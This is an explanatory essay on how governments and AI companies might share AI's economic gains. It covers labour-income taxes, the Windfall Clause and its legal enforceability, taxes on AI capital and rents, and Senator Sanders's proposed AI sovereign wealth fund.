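Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on labour, so they might run short of money if labour's share of income falls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), an American think tank, considers this unlikely. It argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically and for many years, and that most displaced workers will move to new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. It advises governments to leave the tax base alone, spread AI through the economy and help workers retrain.

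Tax revenue could grow even if the labour share fell. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 20%. It collects $26 from $60 of wages and $40 of capital income. In the extreme scenario, where labour receives about $59.80 and capital $72.60, it collects about $32.50 at the same rates, a quarter more. Some of the extra revenue would go to higher wages for police officers and care assistants, who are in the occupations where pay rises by a third.

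### Workers who would still lose

Total labour income can stay the same while millions of people lose. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers have lower wages and 21.5% fewer jobs, so their total pay is 31% lower than it would have been without AI. Workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. For example, cheap architectural plans may lead people to build more houses, which would increase demand for electricians because an AI model can't wire a house.

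Korinek and colleagues calculate that a yearly transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. That transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and they know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote that economists set themselves too easy a goal if they say that progress can make everyone better off without saying how.

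Tabarrok thinks the 9% makes the problem look worse than it is. Many occupations can shrink without anyone retraining, because when an accountant retires, a young person who might have replaced them can become a nurse instead. He concedes that this will not help much by 2030. Using the paper's code, he extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required any transfer to keep total labour income at its level without AI. The paper stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics, which could matter a great deal over ten years.

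Tabarrok also proposes moving taxes from labour to consumption, so that people who live off capital pay more. With a labour share of 45%, workers would pay back about 45 cents of each dollar of tax relief through the new consumption tax and keep 55. A shift worth 5% of GDP would therefore leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP. But if the relief were proportional to wages, cognitive workers would get only about 1.2% of GDP, compared with the 9% they need, because they receive about 43% of wages in the extreme scenario. Electricians, who had already gained, would get more than cognitive workers. He accepts that unemployed people would still need direct payments.

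His precedents are American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, a single settlement of about 5% of GDP. Both show that governments can find large sums quickly, but both are much smaller than 9% of GDP every year. The British payment also went to people with political influence, while those who had been enslaved got nothing. Cognitive workers may have some influence too, since they are a majority of the workforce. Many also own shares, and their part of the 81% rise in capital income would offset some of their lost wages.

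### A dominant owner

Nordhaus's 2.2% applies to an economy in which customers got most of the benefit from the start and innovators' extra profits faded quickly. A company with an AI system that nobody could match might keep a much larger share. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, gives several reasons why AI could concentrate markets. Developing a model costs a great deal but copying it costs very little, so a company with many customers can spread the development cost over more of them than a newcomer can. Its customers also generate data and feedback that help it improve the model.

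Defenders of markets can reply that prices have fallen sharply despite all this. If a free model is a year behind a developer's own, the developer can charge only for that year of progress. Even a monopolist has to leave its customers better off than they would be without the product, or they won't buy it.

A one-year lead could still be worth a lot if AI keeps advancing quickly. The lead could also grow, for instance if the best models helped their owner develop the next ones faster than rivals. A monopolist would then charge more and sell less, so the economy would grow more slowly and less equally unless a regulator stepped in. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* can't show how likely this is, because it assumes competition from the start. Even if developers compete fiercely and models are cheap, chip makers and data centre owners can collect rent when computing is scarce.

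### If machines could do everything

Tabarrok's condition is harder to meet the further the labour share falls. If the share falls from 60% to 30%, output has to double for workers to break even. At 10% it has to be six times as large, and at 1% sixty times. If the share reaches zero, as it could under the full automation that Korinek modelled, no amount of growth is enough. Electricians would then lose the protection they have in the extreme scenario.

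In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht considers it very unlikely that labor's share of income will fall to zero. For that to happen, he argues, people and machines would have to be perfectly interchangeable, with no task in which people kept even a comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in whatever they do least badly relative to machines, even if machines do everything better. Alternatively, capital would have to accumulate so fast that its income dwarfed wages. The return on capital would then have to stay permanently above what savers demand, however much capital there was.

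His argument makes a share of exactly zero implausible, but a share of 5% would also leave workers worse off unless output were at least twelve times as large. And a comparative advantage guarantees only that people have something useful to do, which may not pay enough to live on. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that hammers used to lose value when there were too few people to use them, which limited how much richer their owners could become than everyone else. If robots could use the hammers, inequality of wealth might grow from one generation to the next.

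If growth were fast enough, a government could still afford to replace everyone's wages. If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell to zero, a transfer of only 6% of GDP would give workers as much as they would have earned without AI. If output only doubled, the transfer would have to be 30%.

Existing taxes might not raise the money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that traditional tax bases may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. If wages disappeared, the government that collected $26 from an economy of $100 would need $86 to pay for everything it did before and replace the lost $60 of wages. With only a 20% tax on capital income, it could raise that much only if output more than quadrupled.

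## The case for binding promises made before the profits arrive

Taxes may not raise enough after full automation. One response is to ask AI companies to promise now that they will share any enormous profits, while such profits are unlikely and the promise costs little. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. Bostrom had earlier suggested a simpler version in *Superintelligence*, in which shareholders would keep about the first trillion dollars of profit each year and humanity would get the rest.

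O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the clause to replace taxes, and they are "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt it. But they think it could send money abroad, which taxes rarely do. A national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it.

### How much a company would owe

The report counts profits as a windfall once they reach about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold is about $1.2 trillion, or 18 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The threshold rises with the world economy, so ordinary growth and inflation do not turn a large profit into a windfall. A shorter paper with the same title, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. A percentage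 is fairly easy to check, but lawyers could argue for years about what counts as such a breakthrough.

The report's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets and apply to profits before tax. The last column shows what a company would owe if its profits were 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this bracket | Owed by a company at 2% |
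|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $240 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 |

The total is about $251 billion, which is 0.209% of world output and just over 10% of the company's profits. It would come to about $31 for each person on Earth.

A company that had just reached the 1% threshold would owe less than 1% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the total to rise smoothly, so that a company would always keep more by earning more. They also wanted small payments to start well before a windfall so that both sides could practise. A company that had been paying for years would also find it hard to argue that it had never meant to be bound. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1% of world output.

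How much humanity receives depends on how many companies share the profits. Ten companies each earning 0.9% of world output would together owe 0.08% of world output, while one company earning 9% would owe 1.6%. The clause is therefore aimed at one dominant company and would raise little from a very profitable but competitive industry.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing with an example. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would then owe $488 billion a year. They reduce each future payment by 10% for every year of waiting, and find that the promise costs $649 million in today's terms. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash that year. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, which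 is more usual, gives about $1.1 billion.)

The promise costs more as the company's prospects improve. If the company had a 20% chance of the same windfall, the promise would cost 20 times as much, and even more if the windfall were due in 2035. A leading AI developer would therefore give up much more by signing in 2026 than in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called the project time-sensitive.

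In return, the company might get loyal customers, easier recruitment and gentler treatment from governments. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though AI researchers seem very unlikely to accept such a cut for a clause that may never pay out. The political argument is better. A company that made trillions while millions of people lost their jobs would probably face heavy new taxes or even nationalisation. If it expects to lose the money anyway, it can at least gain goodwill by promising early to share it.

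Investors may still prefer a rival that has not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a signatory sell new shares with a stronger claim to windfall profits than the charities have. But if new shares were entirely exempt from the clause, a company could keep issuing them until the clause covered only a tiny fraction of its profits. It would be safer for the clause to take effect only once every serious competitor has signed.

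### Whether directors may sign

Company directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away trillions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware allows companies to give to charity, and its courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. But the courts expect gifts to be reasonable, and use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court approved the settlement that included the gift without deciding which figure was right.

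A windfall payment could easily exceed 10% of income, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge should look at what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million. The options brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used them in 2012 and 2013. The directors had promised him only a chance of that sum, which would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up. Shareholders who object to a windfall clause would also have to sue within about three years of the signing, because each later payment would carry out an existing contract.

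The argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, so directors who expected such profits within a few years would need strong evidence that signing would help the business.

The clause could take several legal forms. A promise to donate may be enough in the United States, where courts often enforce promises to charities. A contract is safer, provided the recipient does something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's role. The company could pay in cash or shares, or issue bonds that turn into shares once its profits pass the threshold. It could also cap what each share may earn and give away the rest, much as OpenAI once did.

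### Who would hand out the money

The company would owe the money to a named body that the report calls a distributor. The distributor is a party to the contract, so it can sue if the company does not pay. This answers one of the hardest of the six questions to ask of a promise. The report outlines three possible distributors.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. Several managers from different countries would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. An outside organisation would have the right to sue the managers if they misused the money, because without this provision, usually only a state attorney general could sue.

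The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. It could pay out cash or invest for the future, and its beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health and infrastructure.

O'Keefe and colleagues think cash payments to everyone should be only part of any plan. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash. An equal payment of $31 would also give a billionaire as much as a farmer in Malawi. But a fund run by experts has to persuade people to trust those experts, while someone with an equal share in a trust at least knows what they are owed.

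### When rival developers would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used game theory to examine whether companies racing to build transformative AI would want to sign a windfall clause. They started from a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI avoids causing a disaster with probability s, and a disaster would leave every firm with nothing.

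Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. The number e, which the model calls enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing. At e = 0 it is just as happy for a rival to win, and at e = 1 it minds that as much as a disaster. If the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

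Now suppose that the winner must give away a fraction τ of the prize. Let d measure how bad the firms consider these donations, on the same scale as e. The clause reduces the value of winning safely to 1 − τd, and it also makes losing less painful, because the losers get some satisfaction from the donations. It multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the firms pledge half the prize to charity and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 despite the pledge.

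If the firms sign before they know who is ahead, it can be in their interest to pledge everything. The winner and the losers then get the same, so no firm has a reason to cut corners. The paper's main example has two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster without a clause is 23%, and both firms would pledge the whole prize if d were no higher than about 0.4. With five firms, the paper's formulas give a 45% chance of disaster, and the firms would make the same pledge if d were no higher than 0.67. The race without a clause is then so dangerous that they would accept one even if they would rather see a rival win than see the money go to these causes.

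These results depend on the strong assumptions that every competitor signs, only one firm can win, nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and the firms trust each other to pay.

The value of d depends on who controls the donations. Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the winning company's chief executive might control them. A chief executive who owned 10% of the company would normally get 10% of its profits. If half the profits went to charity, they would get 5% and might direct another 50%. A rival who hated the winner's politics would then have even more reason to race. The independent distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would avoid this if companies set them up before the money arrived.

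Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave the clause mid-race, although the leader might want to negotiate a weaker one. Their formulas do not fully support this. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing from it and still has to give money away. In the two-firm example, the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time. Even a leader with a safety of 0.8 would get only 0.6 under a full pledge if d were 0.4, and would do better without the clause. The companies most likely to owe money may therefore want to escape it, so it matters whether they could.

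### Moving the profits elsewhere

A signatory might try to book its profits in another part of its corporate group, much as mining and oil companies do to avoid tax. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *The global allocation of extractive windfalls*, found that when commodity prices jump, extractive multinationals book a significant share of the extra profit in low-tax countries where they extract nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues attribute such tax avoidance by American companies to a rule that let them defer tax on foreign earnings until they brought the money home. A windfall clause would not need such a rule, and it could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they were. The company also could not lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because dividends must come from what is left after its debts.

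The company could also sell its AI to a firm that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause will take two-thirds of that, leaving $1 trillion for shareholders. If the company sold the AI for $2 trillion and the clause took the same proportion, shareholders would get only about $0.7 trillion, so they should refuse any price below $3 trillion.

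John Bridge, then a law student, describes a way around this in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. In his example, a majority shareholder privately believes that one of the company's divisions has an 80% chance of triggering the clause soon. The company sells the division to another firm at a modest price, takes payment in the buyer's shares, and passes those shares on to its own shareholders. The company has made only a modest profit, but its shareholders still own part of the AI through the buyer. To get the sale reversed, the distributor would have to prove that the division was worth enough to trigger the clause and that both seller and buyer acted in bad faith.

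### What a court would order

Bridge worries more broadly that English courts might do little for the distributor even if the distributor proved that the company had broken its promise. The usual remedy is damages, which are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on something that might have happened, the judge estimates the chances but ignores any that are no more than "remote speculation". A judge could see a claim that a company was about to earn more than 1% of world output as that kind of speculation.

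A court can instead order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance, but judges generally refuse if damages would be adequate, as they often are for a promise to pay money. They also won't order it for a promise that was purely a gift, or if it would make a company break a later contract with an innocent buyer. Breaking the promise may therefore be cheaper than keeping it. A company that owed $250 billion, but thought it had a 40% chance of having to pay half, would expect to lose $50 billion plus legal fees.

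A judge would have to speculate about the distributor's loss mainly if a company broke its promise before the profits arrived. If the company had already earned a windfall and refused to pay, the loss would be clear. But companies are likely to be more tempted to break the promise early. To justify the clause to shareholders in Delaware, the directors want to say that a windfall is very unlikely. If they later sell the technology, the same statement could help them argue that the distributor has lost only a remote chance of a payment.

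Bridge suggests several remedies. The parties could appoint a panel of experts to set the damages, or state in the contract that they consider a windfall a realistic possibility, though he thinks a court would probably strike that statement out as a penalty. The distributor could also provide something in return for the promise, so that it isn't a gift. Or the company could promise a special class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something that can't be bought elsewhere. He doubts that any of this would stop a determined company with good lawyers. He considered only English law, but expects similar problems in other common-law countries.

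The company might not need to break the promise. The two parties to a contract can normally agree to change it, and a distributor facing years in court might accept $50 billion now instead of a doubtful claim to $250 billion. The contract could require an independent body to approve any settlement, but somebody would have to choose that body too.

### A promise from a very powerful company

In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2022), the AI safety researcher raised a more basic objection. A company with $11 trillion in annual profits, he wrote, might rationally spend up to $10 trillion in one year on lawyers to get out of the clause. The people drafting it today might have $10 million at most, so the contract would have to hold up in court against an opponent with a million times their budget. The most lopsided case he found was the McLibel trial, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners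 who spent about £30,000 over ten years. McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, less than a thousand times as much.

The $10 trillion figure applies only if the clause would take nearly all of the profits. At the report's illustrative rates, a company that earned $11 trillion in today's economy would owe about $2 trillion, so it would be irrational to spend more than that to escape the clause. Extra legal spending also helps less and less, since the hundredth excellent lawyer adds much less than the first. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

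O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company this rich could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, and that the clause could reduce its power only slightly. This may be a greater danger than the company's lawful spending. They also accept that the clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands. A company too powerful for the courts would probably be too powerful for the tax authorities as well, so the danger is a weak reason to prefer taxes and a better reason to stop any company from becoming that powerful.

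### Gains that never appear as profit

Anthropic would have owed nothing so far under a clause based on profits. Even if the company had no costs, its yearly profits would be about $68 billion, below the $120 billion at which the 1% rate begins. Yet its first-day market value of $1.75 trillion was about 1.5% of world output.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered this problem and thought a clause based on market value looked especially promising, partly because a company cannot push down its own share price without angering its shareholders. But under such a clause, a company may owe money when it has no profits. If we apply the report's brackets to Anthropic's market value instead of its profits, the company would owe about $120 billion. It could not pay that in cash, but it could issue new shares equal to about 7% of its value. The distributor would then gain or lose along with the other shareholders.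 A company should pay such a charge only once, or only on increases in its value, because charging the whole value every year would take far more than the same rates on profits.

Under a profit-based clause, founders and employees who sell their shares before the windfall keep the proceeds, while the people who bought those shares, including workers saving for retirement, bear the cost of the clause. Buyers who know about the clause will pay less for the shares, but probably not much less if they consider a windfall unlikely.

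### No known signatories

No major AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's former profit cap and the share pledges at Anthropic have similar aims, but neither company has made the kind of contract that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust to receive a windfall. Jason, a product manager who wants to revive the idea, writes in the 2026 post *The Intelligence Dividend* that it has "mostly sat on the shelf".

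The Windfall Trust, an organisation that shares its name with one of the report's proposed distributors, has tried to set up a way to receive and distribute the profits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, it aims to create a social safety net open to everyone in the world if AI causes widespread joblessness. In a Foresight Institute talk, *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova said that the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity and that it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the lowest income in the world. This would do far more for a family on $3 a day than an equal payment to everyone, but the trust would need a company or a government to supply the money.

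The organisation now also works on public policy. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says that few policymakers are developing specific responses to AI's economic effects, and that the organisation plans to give governments tools to identify risks and design policies. Its *Brief #12*, from 2026, discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a tax on AI companies' equity and President Trump's interest in voluntary government stakes. Both would let Americans share in a windfall without waiting for companies to sign anything. The brief warns that they could also skew the government's incentives, and raises the problem of inequality between countries, which a global trust was meant to address.

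## The case for taxing or publicly owning AI capital

Unlike a windfall clause, which a company can refuse to sign, a tax is compulsory. A government could tax the owners of AI or become an owner itself, and distribute the money in several ways. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that earns the money.

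Proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ in how much control they give recipients. Philanthropy gives them none. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, while universal basic services would provide necessities such as food, housing and health care for free. Other options are a public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, and universal basic capital, which gives each person shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them. Recipients would have the most control in the arrangement Trammell and Ho imagine, where citizens own particular machines and can switch them off.

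### An income or a stake

Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year in profit, and the government taxes it at 20% to fund a basic income. If the company moves abroad, the government may lose the $20 billion. If citizens own 20% of the company instead, they are entitled to 20% of its dividends wherever it moves, and they can vote on how it is run. But a company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, so its owners may wait years for any cash, while a basic income arrives every month for as long as the legislature keeps funding it.

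Trammell and Ho describe a common worry about how long the payments would last. Democracy and the welfare state developed in economies that needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike. If robots did all the work, nobody would fear a strike, and a government that stopped the payments might lose very little. A citizen who could switch off a machine would regain some of the leverage workers had.

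They suspect this is too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. That example is somewhat reassuring, but pensioners vote in democracies where most adults still work, and many workers expect to be pensioners themselves. It does not show that the payments would continue if hardly anyone's work had market value.

If owning capital is safer than relying on an income, people could use their basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might still hand out capital. First, people might save too little or invest badly. Second, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and can vote its shares as a block. Third, concentrated ownership may harm everyone, because very rich owners can gain political power. Someone who sells shares to a billionaire gets the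 full price, but the sale also slightly increases the billionaire's power over everyone else.

### Which taxes would still work

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers how governments should raise money as AI takes over more of the economy.

| | Taxes on labour | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
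| People earn little from work but still consume most output | Negligible | Main | Supporting |
| AI systems absorb most output themselves | Negligible | Negligible | Main |

Consumption taxes keep raising revenue for longer than labour taxes because they also reach people who live off their wealth. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t / (1 + t) on wages and existing wealth. At a 25% rate, a founder with $20 billion can buy only $16 billion of goods, which is like losing 20% of the fortune. The rate is the same whenever the founder spends the money, so the tax does not discourage saving.

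Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI. They approve of taxing the AI services that people buy for themselves, but taxing the AI that businesses use is less efficient at this stage. A hospital that had to pay extra to analyse scans with AI would analyse fewer of them, or charge more. Korinek and Lockwood would generally delay taxes on computing hardware and robots until AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, though they note such taxes might also steer companies towards technology that helps workers.

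A recent proposal in the House of Representatives would tax major AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that the rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and that the money would create jobs in fields like construction, infrastructure and care. Unemployment is a much better trigger than a company's own announcement that AGI has arrived, because a government agency already publishes the unemployment rate. But the tax could also rise in an ordinary recession unrelated to AI. Much of it would fall on AI that businesses use, unless the final law exempted that use.

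Consumption taxes bring in little if the owners of AI hardly consume, and someone with $200 billion can't easily spend most of it. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all capital and spends part of the output on goals that don't benefit people. Each year the government takes a fraction τ of what remains and gives it to people, and the entity reinvests the rest. A higher τ raises people's consumption now but leaves less capital to grow.

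If people's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, and they give each year β times the weight of the year before, their total utility is

ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + a constant

which is highest when

τ = 1 − β

People who value consumption next year at 96% of consumption this year should take 4% of the AI's capital each year. If that capital could grow by 20% a year and people were less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate would be about 11%. Both rates assume that the government can still tax an entity that owns everything, which may be the hardest part of the plan.

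### Rents and ordinary returns

Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents at any stage, if the government can identify them. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, and its investors could earn 8% a year on something equally risky. They will build it only if they expect to earn at least $80 million a year, which economists call the normal return. If the data centre earns exactly $80 million and the government takes a quarter of it, investors will put their money elsewhere. If it earns $200 million because computing is scarce, the extra $120 million is rent, and the government could take 90% of that and they would still build the data centre.

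A tax office doesn't know what return an investor needed. A cash-flow tax avoids this problem by letting a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once and then taxing everything the investment earns. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect pays for half of a data centre and receives half of its earnings. If the data centre earns only a normal return of 8%, the government gets the same return on what it put in, and it comes out ahead only if the data centre earns more.

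Norway taxes oil and gas profits at 78%, mostly through a cash-flow tax, and companies still drill there. But under such a tax the government has to bear its share of the losses too. A similar tax on AI might mean large payments to OpenAI for years, in the hope of even larger receipts later. If the government taxed profits without refunding losses, it would discourage people from taking the risk.

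Korinek and Lockwood also suggest taxing assets that nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum and some unique datasets. Taxing these heavily does not reduce their supply. Chips and data centres may look scarce for a few years, but people can build more of them, so a heavy tax could reduce their supply.

### When AI profits could pay for a basic income

Nayebi calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a basic income. Let R be AI income as a share of GDP, Θ the share of it that the government captures, and c the share that goes on operating and compliance costs. The government can afford payments worth a share b of GDP if

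Θ (1 − c) R ≥ b

In Nayebi's model, R depends on how productive AI makes automated tasks:

R = (γα)^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here γ is the productivity of automated tasks compared with the time before AI, and α is the share of tasks that machines can do. A is general productivity, κ is the capital stock divided by annual output, and σ measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another. Substituting this into the first condition and solving for γ gives the threshold

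γ* = [ b / ( Θ (1 − c) α^(1/σ) (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ) ) ]^σ

For the United States, Nayebi sets b at 11% of GDP, enough to pay each adult $12,000 a year. Nayebi assumes that the government captures 14.5% of AI income, the effective federal tax rate on company profits, that costs take 60%, that machines can do 42% of tasks, and that σ is 0.66. With A at about 1.07 and κ at about 3.3, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as before to reach the threshold. If the government captured a third of AI income, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times.

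The 5.6 can't be right, however. With those figures, the government gets 14.5% of the 40% that is left after costs, or 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income. To pay out 11% of GDP, it would need AI income of 190% of GDP, but AI income can't exceed the economy's total income. The formula gives this impossible result because it holds κ fixed however productive AI becomes. If the government captured a third of what is left after costs, it would get 13.2 cents of each dollar, so AI income would have to be 83% of GDP. That is possible only in an economy where people earn very little from anything else.

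If costs are this high, AI could not fund this basic income at today's tax rate. Even if AI earned all the income in the economy, the government would have to capture at least 27.5% of it. Nayebi argues that raising the public's share from a low level to a moderate one matters a great deal, and the corrected arithmetic strengthens that argument. A payment of 5% of GDP would be much easier to fund. If the government captured a third of AI income, that income would have to be 38% of GDP.

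Governments can also raise their share of profits by owning assets. Nayebi points out that the United Arab Emirates taxes company profits at only 9%, but Abu Dhabi has large state investment funds. Singapore's government may spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves.

### Senator Sanders's bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It covers companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Its coverage extends well beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the government would take a stake only in the AI business.

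Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. The American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition?*, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, because 50 would give the government only a third. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their percentage of the company would halve. The bill would also give the Treasury half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes.

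A commission of seven people would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the votes allowed. With half the votes, it could block most decisions that need a majority but could not pass them alone. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals even if that reduced profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

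Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 to each of about 345 million people would cost $345 billion, or 4.9% of the fund's value, which is within the 5% the bill allows to be spent each year. A half stake in Anthropic, at its first-day price, would supply only about an eighth of the $7 trillion.

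The source of the cash is less clear. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are still losing money. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, so the $1,000 would have to wait for much larger dividends unless the commission chose to sell. People would have no legally enforceable right to the $1,000, and Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

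Sanders's office adds that the companies would bear any losses in their value, not the federal government. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments people receive would depend on the fund's value, so a crash in AI shares would reduce them.

The bill's findings apply the inheritance argument to humanity's books, songs, code and ideas. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, similarly argues that the models would be worthless without the public's data. But the bill's 50% has the same weakness as Simon's 90%, because the models also need chips and engineers. The bill would also pay only Americans, although the argument is about humanity.

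### Voluntary stakes

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. According to the summary of Sanders's bill, OpenAI wanted the fund to give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Under this plan, companies would give shares voluntarily, and Fortune cited industry estimates of a 1% to 5% stake.

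Trump liked the idea. In June he said of the American public, "It would make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026), and a few days later he said the public would become "very rich" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*, 2026). If the companies behind the $7 trillion estimate all gave up 5% of their shares, the stake would be worth about $700 billion. An annual payout of 5% would give each American about $100, while a 1% stake would pay $20.

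Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. The shares might go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. Anthropic has supported both accounts that give people capital and national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

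Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, hopes private donors will fund the Trump Accounts. He predicted in Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B* that companies and philanthropists would commit more than $100 billion within a year. Divided equally, that would be about $1,400 for each of roughly 73 million Americans under 18. The accounts would make children direct owners, which a government fund would not, but adults without savings would get nothing.

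| | Sanders's bill | Voluntary stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI sales | Companies that agree to take part |
| To whom | A federal fund | Undecided: perhaps a public fund or Trump Accounts |
| How much | Half of all shares | Perhaps 1–5% |
| What triggers payment | Passing the sales threshold | An agreement with the government |
| Who can change the terms | Congress | The company and the government |
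| Who can sue | The government for the shares, but no resident for a payment | Depends on the agreement |

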